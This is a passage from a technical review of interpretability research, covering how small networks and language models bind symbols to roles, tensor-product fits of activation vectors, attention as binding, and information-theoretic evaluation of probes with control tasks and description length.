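| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0%; 100 tokens: 5% | 500 tokens or more: close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
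| Tokens tied to one role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |

The low flip rate with 200 prompts isn't surprising, because those networks memorised their training data and failed on new prompts. The last row is more informative. It covers networks trained on tokens tied to one role, meaning each token was always A or always B during training. These networks were almost perfect on new prompts of the same kind, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that they had learned something different. Li and Webb measured this row's flip rates on prompts that reversed the tokens' roles.

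A larger vocabulary helps because it makes memorising examples less useful. With 50 tokens, there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 ways to choose A and B, which makes 4,900 examples under the two rules. A training set of 2 million prompts contains each example about 400 times, so a network could learn the rule for each one separately. With 10,000 tokens, there are about 200 million examples, and a training set of the same size can include at most 1% of them. Memorised examples are then almost useless on new prompts, but comparing the third token with the first two always works.

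When each token has a fixed role in training, a network can learn an even simpler shortcut. If "hen" is always A, then an example that ends in "hen" must follow ABA, so the network can identify the pattern without comparing tokens. The shortcut fails when tokens can take either role. Networks that had learned the shortcut from a vocabulary of 100 tokens also failed when the researchers reversed the roles. With much larger vocabularies, networks passed this test even if every token had a fixed role in training, perhaps because one comparison is easier to learn than thousands of separate roles.

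A network can also start with a shortcut and replace it later. With 50 tokens, the 12-layer network reached 95% accuracy while its flip rate was still 0%. The flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps as it took to reach that accuracy. A network with two layers and about half a million parameters took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that this network was too small to learn the shortcut.

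Architecture mattered much less than they expected. They changed three features of the transformer that might help it handle symbols:

- Giving each position its own weights in part of each layer left the flip rate at 100%.
- Using the same vectors as queries, keys and values also left it at 100%.
- Replacing the dot product in attention with a small learned network reduced it to about 90%.

A multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, reached 100% accuracy in all five runs. It took about 40,000 steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

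This shows that a network doesn't need attention to learn a rule signal that works for any token. It is weaker evidence that the perceptron uses the same mechanism. The perceptron has no separate activation vector for each token, so Li and Webb had to add the difference to its whole hidden state, which is a less precise edit. Adding tags can't be enough if all the tokens share the same directions in one vector, as the algebra for Alice and Bob shows. The perceptron must either keep the tokens in separate parts of its hidden state or combine them in a non-linear way, and Li and Webb don't establish which.

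The binding task gave similar results. The researchers swapped the average vectors for "the question is about the first pair" and "the question is about the second pair". The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% with larger ones, and both the transformer and the perceptron reached 100%. When each token was always an entity or always an attribute, the flip rate fell to 44%. Ordinary language is somewhat like this, since "Alice" is nearly always a name and "tall" nearly always a description, so it isn't obvious how diverse a language model's training data is in this respect.

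The networks also developed only one of the three kinds of head that Yang and colleagues found in Llama, the symbol abstraction heads. Instead of using the other two, they applied the rule by gradually rotating the activation vectors at the final position until the right token lay along the directions that the output layer reads. Li and Webb suspect that the other two kinds need a greater variety of rules to develop, and more uncertainty about which rule applies. Their networks had fewer than 100 million parameters and were trained mostly on prompts of five arbitrary tokens, so the delays and thresholds may be quite different in a large model trained on ordinary text.

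## Can a learned code be rewritten as an algebraic one?

Each of the experiments on binding tested one kind of tag or position. A more ambitious approach is to look for a formula that reproduces a network's whole activation vector. If a tensor product representation does this well, its known operations for reading and editing should also work on the network.

### Fitting the formula

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) introduced such a method in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*. Their networks had an encoder, which reads a list of digits into one activation vector h, and a decoder, which writes out a list from h. The method has four steps:

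1. Train the network and freeze its weights.
2. Choose a set of roles and describe each input as role–filler pairs. With positions as roles, the list 2, 1, 7 becomes "2 in first place", "1 in second place" and "7 in third place".
3. Learn a vector for each filler, a vector for each role and a linear map W that together bring the formula's output as close as possible to h.
4. Feed that output to the network's own decoder in place of h, with no further training.

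In its current version, which adds a constant vector b, the formula is

h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b

W acts on the summed table after its entries are written out as one long list. W is needed because the table rarely has as many entries as the network has units, and because the network may store a rotated or stretched version of the code.

Substitution accuracy is the share of lists that the decoder then gets completely right. A high value means that the formula preserves what the decoder relies on and that the network's vectors are roughly the ones the formula produces. It doesn't mean that the network computes outer products.

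### Guessing the roles

The researchers have to guess the roles, and the 2018 study compared six guesses. In the list 5, 2, 4, the role of the digit 2 could be its place from the left, its place from the right, both together, its two neighbours, or its position in a tree that groups the digits. The sixth scheme, a bag of words, gives every digit the same role, so the order is lost.

Most of the networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), recurrent networks that learn how much of each entry in their state to overwrite at each step. They had 60 units and handled lists of up to six digits. The table gives substitution accuracies for networks that read and wrote in one direction. Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the two ends of the list.

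| Task | From left | From right | Both | Neighbours | Tree | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The task largely determined which roles fitted. A network that copies a sequence must output the first digit first, and its code mostly records positions counted from the left. The code of a network that reverses the sequence records positions counted from the right. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and a bag of words fitted that network almost as well as any other scheme, so the network had apparently discarded most of the order. The good fit in the "both" column doesn't show that a network records both counts, because a formula with both can always ignore one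 of them.

The roles also depended on the network's architecture. Only tree roles fitted a network built around trees, and no scheme fitted a network that read and wrote the list in both directions. That network copied only 83% of lists correctly, perhaps because each direction had just 30 units. It may have used roles that nobody tried, a code that isn't a tensor product, or no reliable code at all. When McCoy and colleagues combined different encoders and decoders, the decoder influenced the roles more than the encoder did.

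They also approximated the vectors that four models produced from natural sentences. On three of the four language test tasks, a bag of words was about as good a substitute as any structured scheme. On the fourth, judging whether one sentence follows from another, tree roles preserved 76% of the classifications based on one tree-shaped model's vectors, compared with 58% for a bag of words. Sentence pairs designed to isolate word order revealed only weak structure in all four models. The researchers suggest that, as with sorting, the models' training tasks hardly required structure.

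### Language models

Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to newer models as well as to small recurrent networks. The small networks copied or reversed lists of six numbers, each between 0 and 19. Each network had 256 units and was either a simple recurrent network or a gated one (a GRU or an LSTM). Averaged over the six combinations of network and task, substitution accuracy was 99.97% and R², the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the formula accounts for, was 0.94. The two measures can differ a good deal. For the simple network that reversed lists, the formula missed 17% of the variation, but the decoder made no errors.

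For natural language, Zhang and McCoy used 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs, with subject, verb and object as the roles. They fitted the vectors from three embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into a single vector, and R² was between 0.90 and 0.94. For three language models, they fitted the last-layer vector at the full stop, and R² was between 0.64 and 0.74. They suggest this was lower because language models aren't trained to summarise a sentence at the full stop. They had no decoder to test these fits, and R² alone can't show whether the unexplained quarter to third of the variance in the language models' vectors matters.

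McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of rewriting a sentence, such as making it passive. They fitted a formula to each layer and used it to replace the vectors of all input tokens that differed between examples. With the best roles, the model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

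These roles were much more elaborate than "first" or "subject". Each token's vector had one term for the token itself and one for every earlier token, and each role combined the two tokens' positions in the task. The program task had 3,771 roles. The flexibility added by having more roles doesn't seem to be the main reason for the good fit. On lists of letters, a scheme with 729 roles based on neighbours did worse than one with 21 roles based on position.

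The formula also predicts how to edit a vector. To move the adjective in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the binding of "polite" to its old role from every vector that should contain it, and added the binding to its new role. GPT-OSS then usually behaved as if the input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, 90% had the intended effect. Editing a word's own vectors was nearly enough to change the word, but changing a role generally required editing the vectors of other tokens too. The success of these edits is better evidence than R² that the model uses the structure in the formula.

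### Four methods from one formula

Zhang and McCoy's main argument is that the formula explains why four standard methods of interpretability work. The simplest is the analogy. If h(2, 1, 7) is the vector for the list 2, 1, 7, the formula predicts that

h(2, 1, 7) − h(3, 1, 0) + h(3, 5, 0) = h(2, 5, 7)

Every term on the left cancels except those for 2 in first place, 5 in second and 7 in third. In the small networks, the candidate closest to the left-hand side was the correct list 99.2% of the time. The change from 1 to 5 in second place should also equal W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂), where f₅ and f₁ represent the numbers 5 and 1. Adding this to h(2, 1, 7) worked at least as well and did not require running the network on the other two lists.

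A linear probe is the same as unbinding. Suppose a probe has to find the filler of role j. It can first undo b and W to recover the table T, then multiply T by the unbinding vector uⱼ to get the filler, and finally compare the result with every known filler vector:

T = W⁺(h − b), folded back into a table

scores = F T uⱼ

W⁺ reverses W as far as possible, and the rows of F are the filler vectors. Subtracting b only adds a constant to each score, and every other step is linear. The whole calculation therefore multiplies h by one matrix and adds a constant, as a linear probe does.

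The earlier example gives a small case. The table for "dog bites man" has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), or (1, 0, 1, 1) as a list. Suppose a network with four units stores this list after adding the third entry to the first and then adding 5 to the first, so that h = (7, 0, 1, 1). The unbinding vector for the agent, (1, −1), subtracts the second column of the table from the first. The scores are therefore

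dog: h₁ − h₂ − h₃ − 5 = 1

man: h₃ − h₄ = 0

For "man bites dog", h is (7, 1, 1, 0), and the same probe gives 0 for dog and 1 for man.

Real networks are harder because W has no exact inverse. In the digit experiments, the table had 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, while most of the networks' vectors had 256. Zhang and McCoy use an approximate inverse, tuned on 128 examples with known tables. They have no firm explanation of why it works, but suggest that the tables may vary in only a few directions. The small number of possible bindings supports this, since 20 numbers in six places make only 120 different ones.

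Probes built this way did about as well as trained ones in most cases, and usually badly where trained ones did badly.

| Network and item | Trained probe | Built probe |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, copying, third number | 99.8% | 93.2% |
| GRU, reversing, first number | 58.7% | 57.3% |
| LSTM, reversing, first number | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| ModernBERT (an embedding model), subject | 99.3% | 89.6% |
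| EmbeddingGemma (another), subject | 99.8% | 100.0% |

The GRU itself reversed every test list correctly, so its state must contain the first number even though both linear probes often miss it.

The third method is the sparse autoencoder, a model that rebuilds activation vectors from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Zhang and McCoy built one from the formula, with a feature for each possible word in each slot, such as "actor as subject". It accounted for 96% of the variation on average. They also measured how often a feature was more active on a sentence with its word in the right slot than on one without. The average for each model was between 95% and 100%, compared with 73% to 98% for ordinary sparse autoencoders. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the autoencoder built from the formula started with the researchers' own list of words and slots. Autoencoders trained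 with the same labels scored between 97% and 100%.

The fourth method is activation patching. Zhang and McCoy gave language models texts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the next word should be "actor". Patching in a vector from the same text with "linguist" in place of "actor" can change the answer to "linguist". The formula predicts that the two vectors differ by W((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject), so they added this difference to the original vector instead of copying a vector from a second run. They tried this at every layer and token position in three language models. The effects of the two kinds of patch had a correlation of at least 0.999.

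### Does the same word have the same filler?

All four derivations would also work for a network that had an unrelated vector for every word in every slot and added up the three it needed. "Actor as subject" would then have nothing in common with "actor as object", which is the objection Fodor and Pylyshyn raised with their example of John. But the terms in an analogy would still cancel, and the right patch would still be the difference between two vectors.

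The formula could fit this code perfectly. Zhang and McCoy gave each filler vector 128 or 256 entries for a vocabulary of 82 words, and each role vector four entries for three roles, so every word and every role can have its own entry. If they do, each outer product is a table with a single 1, in a different cell for each combination of word and role, and W can map each cell to any vector.

A good fit therefore shows that the activation vector is close to a sum with one term per slot, so 159 vectors and a constant are enough to approximate the vectors of all 29,645 sentences. But the fit doesn't show that the terms for "actor" share a filler.

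McCoy and colleagues point out this loophole and demonstrate it with a network whose encoder gave each letter in each position its own random vector. They trained only the decoder. The formula fitted this network well but failed completely on combinations left out of the fitting. When the encoder was a real tensor product, the formula handled the left-out combinations. The useful test is therefore whether the formula can predict combinations it was never fitted to.

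Zhang and McCoy ran this test on the small networks and the embedding models. For the small networks, they left out one number in each position, such as 7 in second place, and then tested the formula on 5,000 lists that each contained at least one of the omitted number-position pairs. Substitution accuracy was as follows.

| Network | Copy | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM | 96% | 95% |
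| GRU | 82% | 91% |

For the embedding models, they left out seven occupations as subjects and seven others as objects. Average R² was 0.97 on new sentences with familiar combinations and 0.95 on sentences with the left-out combinations. If a word's terms in different slots were unrelated, the formula would have had no basis for predicting the sentences with left-out combinations.

The digit result is weaker than it looks, because correct answers can come from elimination, which McCoy and colleagues use as a baseline. If five numbers are in place and only the sixth's position is unknown, it must go in the one place left. With n missing combinations, guessing this way is right once in n! attempts, so it is always right when n is 1, as it probably was for most of these lists. The average R² of 0.93 on the same lists is harder to explain by elimination.

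Zhang and McCoy did not run the test on language models, but McCoy and colleagues did. For the vectors at full stops in three models, they used examples with five missing combinations, where guessing succeeds once in 120 attempts. An ordinary fit had an accuracy of 0.00. When they penalized the formula for using more entries in its filler and role vectors, accuracy rose to between 0.86 and 0.90. So the language models did have shared fillers that the ordinary fit had missed. Zhang and McCoy's fits to language models had no such penalty, so their R² is weak evidence about shared fillers.

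The penalised formula also beat guessing on five of the six GPT-OSS tasks. The exception was arithmetic, where it scored 0.43 with two missing combinations, slightly worse than the 0.5 for guessing.

These combinations were left out of the fit, but they had appeared in the networks' training data, or at least could well have. The results therefore don't show that a network can handle a new combination. McCoy and colleagues note that networks trained with "hedgehog" only as a subject often make mistakes when it is an object. They suggest that training may give a network shared fillers only for the combinations it was trained on. Such a network would have structured representations, but not the full systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain.

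### What the roles mean

In Zhang and McCoy's sentences, the subject is always the second word, so a role labeled "subject" may actually be "second word". McCoy and colleagues separated the two by varying the sentence structure. For the vectors at full stops, roles based on word position, counted from both ends, fitted better than grammatical roles. In the GPT-OSS tasks, grammatical roles fitted slightly better than positional ones. The role labels therefore depend on which alternatives the researchers tested and whether those alternatives differed in the sentences they used.

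The fit also can't show which algebraic code a network uses. Circular convolution and binding with sign vectors are both linear operations on the outer product, so W can perform either. McCoy and colleagues note that the same is true of every major vector symbolic architecture, and they claim only that networks combine fillers and roles by some kind of multiplication and then add the results.

McCoy and colleagues also trained separate decoders to reconstruct varied sentences from the model's vector at the full stop. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoders were right 71% of the time with the model's real vectors and 96% of the time with the formula's substitutes, even though they had been trained on the real ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has a symbolic structure but realises it imperfectly. This would put language models between the two sides of Fodor and Pylyshyn's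 dilemma, because they would use symbols without implementing them exactly.

The comparison shows that the decoders rely on the kind of structure in the formula. But the formula starts from the correct words, whereas the real vector may have lost some of them. It is also unclear whether the rest of the real vector is noise or information that the formula leaves out, such as how plausible the sentence is.

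### Storing order by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found an apparent exception to the pattern. They trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. The smallest networks appeared to mark an item's position by the size of its vector rather than its direction.

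A simple version uses the vectors dog = (1, 0) and man = (0, 1), and multiplies them by 100 in first place, 10 in second and 1 in third. The sequence dog, man, dog becomes

100·dog + 10·man + 1·dog = (101, 10)

The largest entry shows that the first item is "dog". Subtracting 100·dog leaves (1, 10), so the second item is "man", and subtracting 10·man leaves (1, 0), so the third is "dog" again. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the decoder has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

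A linear probe can't read the second item directly from the vector. The second entry of the vector is 10, 11, 110 or 111 if "man" is in second place, and 0, 1, 100 or 101 if it isn't. No threshold separates the two groups, and the first entry doesn't help because the two entries always add up to 111.

Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses about how the network's state stores a sequence by editing the state and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. The first was that each position has its own subspace, or set of directions. They learned the directions for each position and replaced the state's values along them with those from another sequence. The second was that each pair of neighbouring items has its own subspace. The third was that each symbol has a vector whose scale depends on the symbol's position. They learned these vectors and scales, then added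 the scaled difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's to the state.

| Units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbours | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A scale for each position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The gates help explain the difference. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, so later items entered the state at a smaller scale. In one with 1,024 units, different gates closed sharply at different times, which reserved some units for each position. The scaled edit also works in the larger network, probably because it learns a separate scale for every unit and can reproduce this pattern.

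Small networks may use magnitudes because they have too few dimensions for any other code. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, which is a lot to keep apart in 64 dimensions, while a magnitude code needs only 30 directions. On the 64-unit networks, probes that read the whole sequence at once failed, even when they were non-linear, but probes that used each answer to help find the next one succeeded.

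Zhang and McCoy reply that a tensor product can represent codes like this. They point to their own GRUs and LSTMs, where linear probes failed at some positions but the formula was an almost perfect substitute. The algebra supports them, since each item in the dog and man example is a filler multiplied by a role, and the roles are the single numbers 100, 10 and 1. Csordás and colleagues made their edit by subtracting one scaled symbol and adding another, and the edits to GPT-OSS have the same form.

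But three numbers can't be linearly independent, so these roles break Smolensky's condition for exact unbinding. The formula can describe how such a code is built without providing a linear way to decode it. The counterexample therefore refutes the strong claim that every feature has its own direction, but not the claim that the vector is a sum of fillers multiplied by roles.

The experimental support for the reply is less complete. Zhang and McCoy's networks had 256 units, a size at which Csordás and colleagues could already edit neighbouring pairs linearly. The GRUs that McCoy and colleagues fitted in 2018 had only 60 units, but ten digits in six positions make 60 combinations, so the networks may have had room for a separate direction for each. A better test would fit the formula to a network known to depend on magnitudes.

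It isn't clear how much this matters for large models. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that a magnitude code suits tasks that use the items in order or in reverse, but not tasks that use them in arbitrary order. They studied only GRUs, though they suspect that transformers could learn something similar, because transformers also have to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions.

### Is attention a form of unbinding?

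In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) goes further and proposes that attention, the transformer's basic operation, already approximates the algebra. In this account, keys are roles, values are fillers, and a query retrieves the filler whose role it matches. The vector that passes from layer to layer accumulates the results.

For linear attention the comparison is exact. Its matrix S is the sum of the outer products vᵢ ⊗ kᵢ, and reading it with a query q gives

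S q = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … + vₙ(kₙ·q)

This is Smolensky's simpler method of unbinding, with its need for roles at right angles.

Ordinary attention differs from linear attention because it uses a softmax. Suppose a query has a score of 5 with the right key and 2.5 with a wrong one. Linear attention would return the wrong value at half the strength of the right one. Softmax gives the two values weights of about 92% and 8%, which suppresses most of the error. This resembles the clean-up step of an algebraic code more than unbinding.

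A transformer also has less to unbind, since each token already has its own slot. The output of attention is an average of values and doesn't include the keys, so the comparison better explains how a model might retrieve a filler than how it binds the filler to a role.

Dhayalkar accepts that the match is loose. The match requires keys that are nearly at right angles to each other and attention that concentrates on a few tokens, and real attention heads often have neither. Dhayalkar blames these departures for some reasoning errors, such as confusing two variables. This is plausible, since Feng and Steinhardt found that models confuse tags that are close together, but the usual view of attention as looking up a value by its key predicts the same confusion. Dhayalkar calls the paper a conceptual synthesis and proposes ways to measure how closely a head follows the algebra. These measurements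 could support the proposal if they predicted a model's errors better than the overlap between its keys and queries alone.

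## What does it show when information can be read out?

A tensor product formula describes a whole activation vector. More often, researchers ask whether they can read a single property from the vector, such as a word's part of speech or the number of objects in a picture. The standard measure from information theory is mutual information, but for an ordinary network its value is almost the same whatever the network has learned. Most researchers therefore train a probe and then have to work out what its accuracy means.

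### Mutual information

The entropy H of a variable measures uncertainty in bits. If a network receives one of four equally likely inputs, finding out which one takes two yes-or-no questions, so the entropy is 2 bits. The mutual information between the input X and the activation vector h is the uncertainty that disappears when someone learns h:

I(X; h) = H(X) − H(X | h)

H(X | h) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once h is known. In the four-unit code for three apes and an onion, every item has its own pattern, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 2 bits. The local code for the same items also gives 2 bits, as does any code that keeps them distinct.

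Mutual information does not depend on how a network arranges its information. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, saw this as an advantage, because two networks can hold the same information in different units. But training may change only the arrangement, and the measure would then miss what training did.

An ordinary network always gives the same vector for the same input. If its units use a smooth activation function such as tanh, which maps each number to a different value between −1 and 1, different inputs almost always get different vectors. For a finite list of inputs, the vector then identifies the input exactly, so the mutual information I(X; h) equals the input's entropy H(X) in every layer, before and after training. For continuous inputs, I(X; h) is infinite. For example, the exact value of tanh(0.001·x) determines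 x to any number of decimal places, and each further place adds about 3.3 bits.

### What binned estimates measured

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby rounded the activations of each unit, which gave them finite values of mutual information that changed during training. They trained small tanh networks on 12 on–off inputs, which have 4,096 combinations and so an entropy of 12 bits. They divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins, treated all values in a bin as the same, and calculated the mutual information between the input and the rounded vector. In a short first phase of training, the layers gained information about the correct label. In a much longer second phase, the layers lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit.

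But Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the true mutual information in such a network is constant, so the changes must have come from the rounding. When they repeated the calculation with smaller and smaller bins, the curves approached a flat line at 12 bits.

A single tanh unit shows what the rounding detects. Suppose it receives four equally likely inputs, three from one class and one from another, and training changes its weight and constant term.

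| Input | Class | Before: tanh(0.1x) | After: tanh(2x − 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | A | −0.29 | −0.999999996 |
| −1 | A | −0.10 | −0.99999 |
| 1 | A | 0.10 | −0.96 |
| 3 | B | 0.29 | 0.96 |

Each bin is about 0.067 wide. Before training, the four values fall into four bins, so the estimate is 2 bits. After training, the three values for class A share the lowest bin, and the estimate drops to 0.81 bits. The true figure is still 2 bits, because training changed only the spacing of the four values, and they all still differ.

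Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the binned estimates had been measuring clustering, the tendency of inputs from the same class to move closer together. They found this clustering in ordinary networks too, so the earlier experiments did detect something real. But they also present evidence that clustering may not explain good performance on new data. Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, adds that some networks that are invertible by design, and so can't lose information, performed as well as the best networks of the time.

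To fix this, Goldfeld and colleagues add a little random noise to every unit. Vectors that are close together then become hard to tell apart, so the mutual information is finite and depends on how far apart the vectors are. A network that classified handwritten digits made about 50 errors with or without small amounts of noise. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had also recognised that mutual information is informative only when there is noise. But estimating it takes many samples. For one small network, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion, although 4 million seemed to be enough.

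A similar problem arises when the question is about a property of the input. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves that the vectors of BERT, an early transformer language model, contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the original sentence. Processing can't add information, and it doesn't remove any because different sentences get different vectors. By this standard, a network "encodes" everything that its input determines.

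### Limiting the reader

What distinguishes BERT's vectors from raw text is how easily a limited reader can use them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the reader into the definition. First choose a family V of readers, such as all linear ones. Each reader f takes the vector h and gives a probability f[h](y) to every possible value y of the property. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any reader in the family can achieve:

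H_V(y | h) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[h](y)

The penalty is 0 if the reader gave the correct value a probability of 1, and 1 bit if it gave it ½. V-information is the improvement over readers that receive no vector, written ∅, and so must give the same probabilities every time:

I_V(h → y) = H_V(y | ∅) − H_V(y | h)

V-information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function. If V contains only linear functions with a fixed spread of errors, V-information is proportional to R², so the linear probe for Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count was measuring it. Other probes estimate V-information too, because training a probe means searching a family of functions for the one that best predicts a property from the representation.

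Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original but is almost useless to a reader that can't break the code. Decrypting the message makes that information usable. V-information is also easier to estimate from a limited sample, provided the family of allowed readers isn't too complex.

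### Exclusive-or

The smallest example of the gap has two input bits, a and b, and a label that is 1 when they differ. The two bits determine the label, so their mutual information with the label is 1 bit. A linear reader calculates a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and outputs 1 if s is positive.

| a | b | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | c |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + c |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + c |
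| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + c |

The first and last scores always add up to the same total as the middle two, so no linear reader can get all four right, just as none could pick out green squares and blue circles. The best linear reader, such as s = a + b − ½, gets three right, an accuracy of 75%.

That looks better than chance, but the V-information is zero for readers that convert the score into a probability with the usual logistic function. If the first three answers are right, the last score is as far on the wrong side of zero as the other three combined are on the right side. The penalty for that one confident error outweighs the gains, so the best such reader gives every case a probability of ½.

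Suppose the next layer keeps a and b and adds a unit d that is on exactly when both are on. The label is then a + b − 2d, so a linear reader can get every case right with confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. The V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

### How strong should a probe be?

A larger family of probes always extracts at least as much information, so the result depends on which family a researcher chooses. In the exclusive-or example, a probe with a hidden layer could compute the unit d in that layer and reach 100% accuracy on the original two bits. That accuracy would then depend as much on the probe as on the vectors.

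Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to test what a probe's accuracy shows. They trained probes to label each word with its part of speech, using vectors from ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

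| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on real tags but far better at memorising random ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

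Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the version that is easier to run, the online code, the steps are:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression.
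2. She and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. She uses the probe's predictions to compress the next portion, which costs −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe gave probability p.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, roughly doubling the amount of training data each time.

The total number of bits is the description length. Suppose a probe has to predict 1,000 yes-or-no labels. At first it guesses, which takes 1 bit per label, but eventually it gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, which takes 0.15 bits per label. The total is about 160 bits if the probe reaches that level after 10 examples and about 576 bits if it needs 500, although the final accuracy is the same.

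On the ELMo data, a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units had the following results. The lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At the input layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so selectivity would be negative, but the description length was still shorter for the real tags. A second way of calculating description length, which counts the probe's weights directly, gave similar results. Description length was also stable across ten probe designs, so researchers don't need to search for a probe of the right size.

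### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues argued that limiting the probe was a mistake. Any probe gives a lower bound on mutual information:

I(y; h) ≥ H(y) − the probe's average penalty

A better probe gives a tighter bound on how much information the vectors contain, so a researcher who wants to measure that information should use the best probe available. On this view, there is no difference between the vectors encoding the property and the probe learning the task, since the probe can't succeed unless the vectors contain the information.

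"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" compares h, BERT's representation of a word in a sentence, with a control function, which is calculated from h and discards part of its content. The control used here keeps only the word's identity and drops the rest of the sentence. The difference in information, called the gain, is what context adds. For parts of speech, the estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages, probably because most words are unambiguous. For grammatical relations between words, it was positive in all eleven, but BERT still had at most 12% more information than the control.

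Pimentel and colleagues are right about mutual information, but their own theorem about BERT makes it a poor goal. If the vectors hold exactly the same information as the sentence, a perfect probe would give the same figure for both. They accept this and say that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract, which V-information and description length both provide. The two sides were largely answering different questions, one about what information is present and the other about how easy it is to extract.

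Whether probes are selected by control tasks or control functions may matter less in practice than the argument suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) shows that the two methods are nearly equivalent mathematically, and they largely agreed in the paper's experiments.

Control tasks have a weakness too. A random tag depends only on the word, and the vectors usually reveal the word, so accuracy on random tags partly measures how well the vectors identify words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model itself. This probe scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. It would rank worst in the comparison by selectivity, although it ranked best on the paper's other tests.

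### Controls in recent work

A control has to match the shortcut a probe could take, and that shortcut isn't always memorising words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would work. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do fairly well by reading only the position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes did better than the control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

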